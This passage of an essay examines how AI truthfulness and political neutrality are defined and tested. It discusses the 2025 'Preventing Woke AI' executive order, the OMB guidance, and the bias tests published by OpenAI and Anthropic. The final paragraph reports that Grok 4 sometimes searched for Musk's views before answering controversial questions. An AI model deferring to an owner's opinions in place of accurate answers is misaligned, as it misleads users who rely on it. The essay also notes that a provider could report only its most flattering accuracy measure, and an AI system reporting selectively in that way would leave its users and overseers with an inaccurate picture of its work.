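Both laws treat accuracy as something defined relative to a purpose, much as Parker does for scientific models. A provider that could choose its measure after seeing the results could report only the most flattering one, as the bus company does with its error figures.

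### "Truth-seeking" in Washington

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and it sets out two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

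Almost anyone would accept much of this definition, but the order doesn't specify who decides which information is reliable. Its own examples show why this matters. One complaint is that a model changed the race or sex of popes and other historical figures in pictures. This is a matter of fact that people can check against portraits and records. Another is that a model answered that a user shouldn't "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would find that answer absurd, but it is a moral judgment, so no historical record could show that it is inaccurate.

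The Office of Management and Budget followed in December 2025 with guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Under this guidance, agencies mainly ask suppliers for documents, such as descriptions of the model and rules for its use, and for a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance doesn't set a truthfulness test with a pass mark, so a supplier can promise to seek the truth without first agreeing with the government on how to measure whether it has.

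### How developers test their own claims

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, note that the company ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI doesn't specify by how much, so the ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should guess.

OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to be objective by default. In October 2025 it published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political angles. Another model checks the replies for faults, such as presenting a political opinion as ChatGPT's own or covering only one side. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most questions people ask ChatGPT aren't about politics.

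Anthropic says it aims for even-handedness. A test it published in November 2025 uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and one for an essay supporting its Republican counterpart. A model passes if it helps equally well with both. A Claude model judged the responses and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 94% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%.

The test measures whether a model treats the two sides alike, not whether it is accurate. Two equally persuasive essays could pass even if they contained equally many falsehoods. And if only one side relies on a false claim, an accurate model has to correct that side more often. This difference in treatment might look like bias, so telling bias from accuracy requires knowing which claims are true. Even-handedness is most useful where the disagreement is about values.

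Elon Musk's company xAI has said it wants its Grok models to be "maximally truth-seeking", but that phrase doesn't specify how to measure whether they are. In July 2025, the Associated Press reported that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering questions on controversial subjects. Musk's posts might have contained the right answers, but a model that relies on them is only as accurate as they are. xAI later changed the model's instructions.
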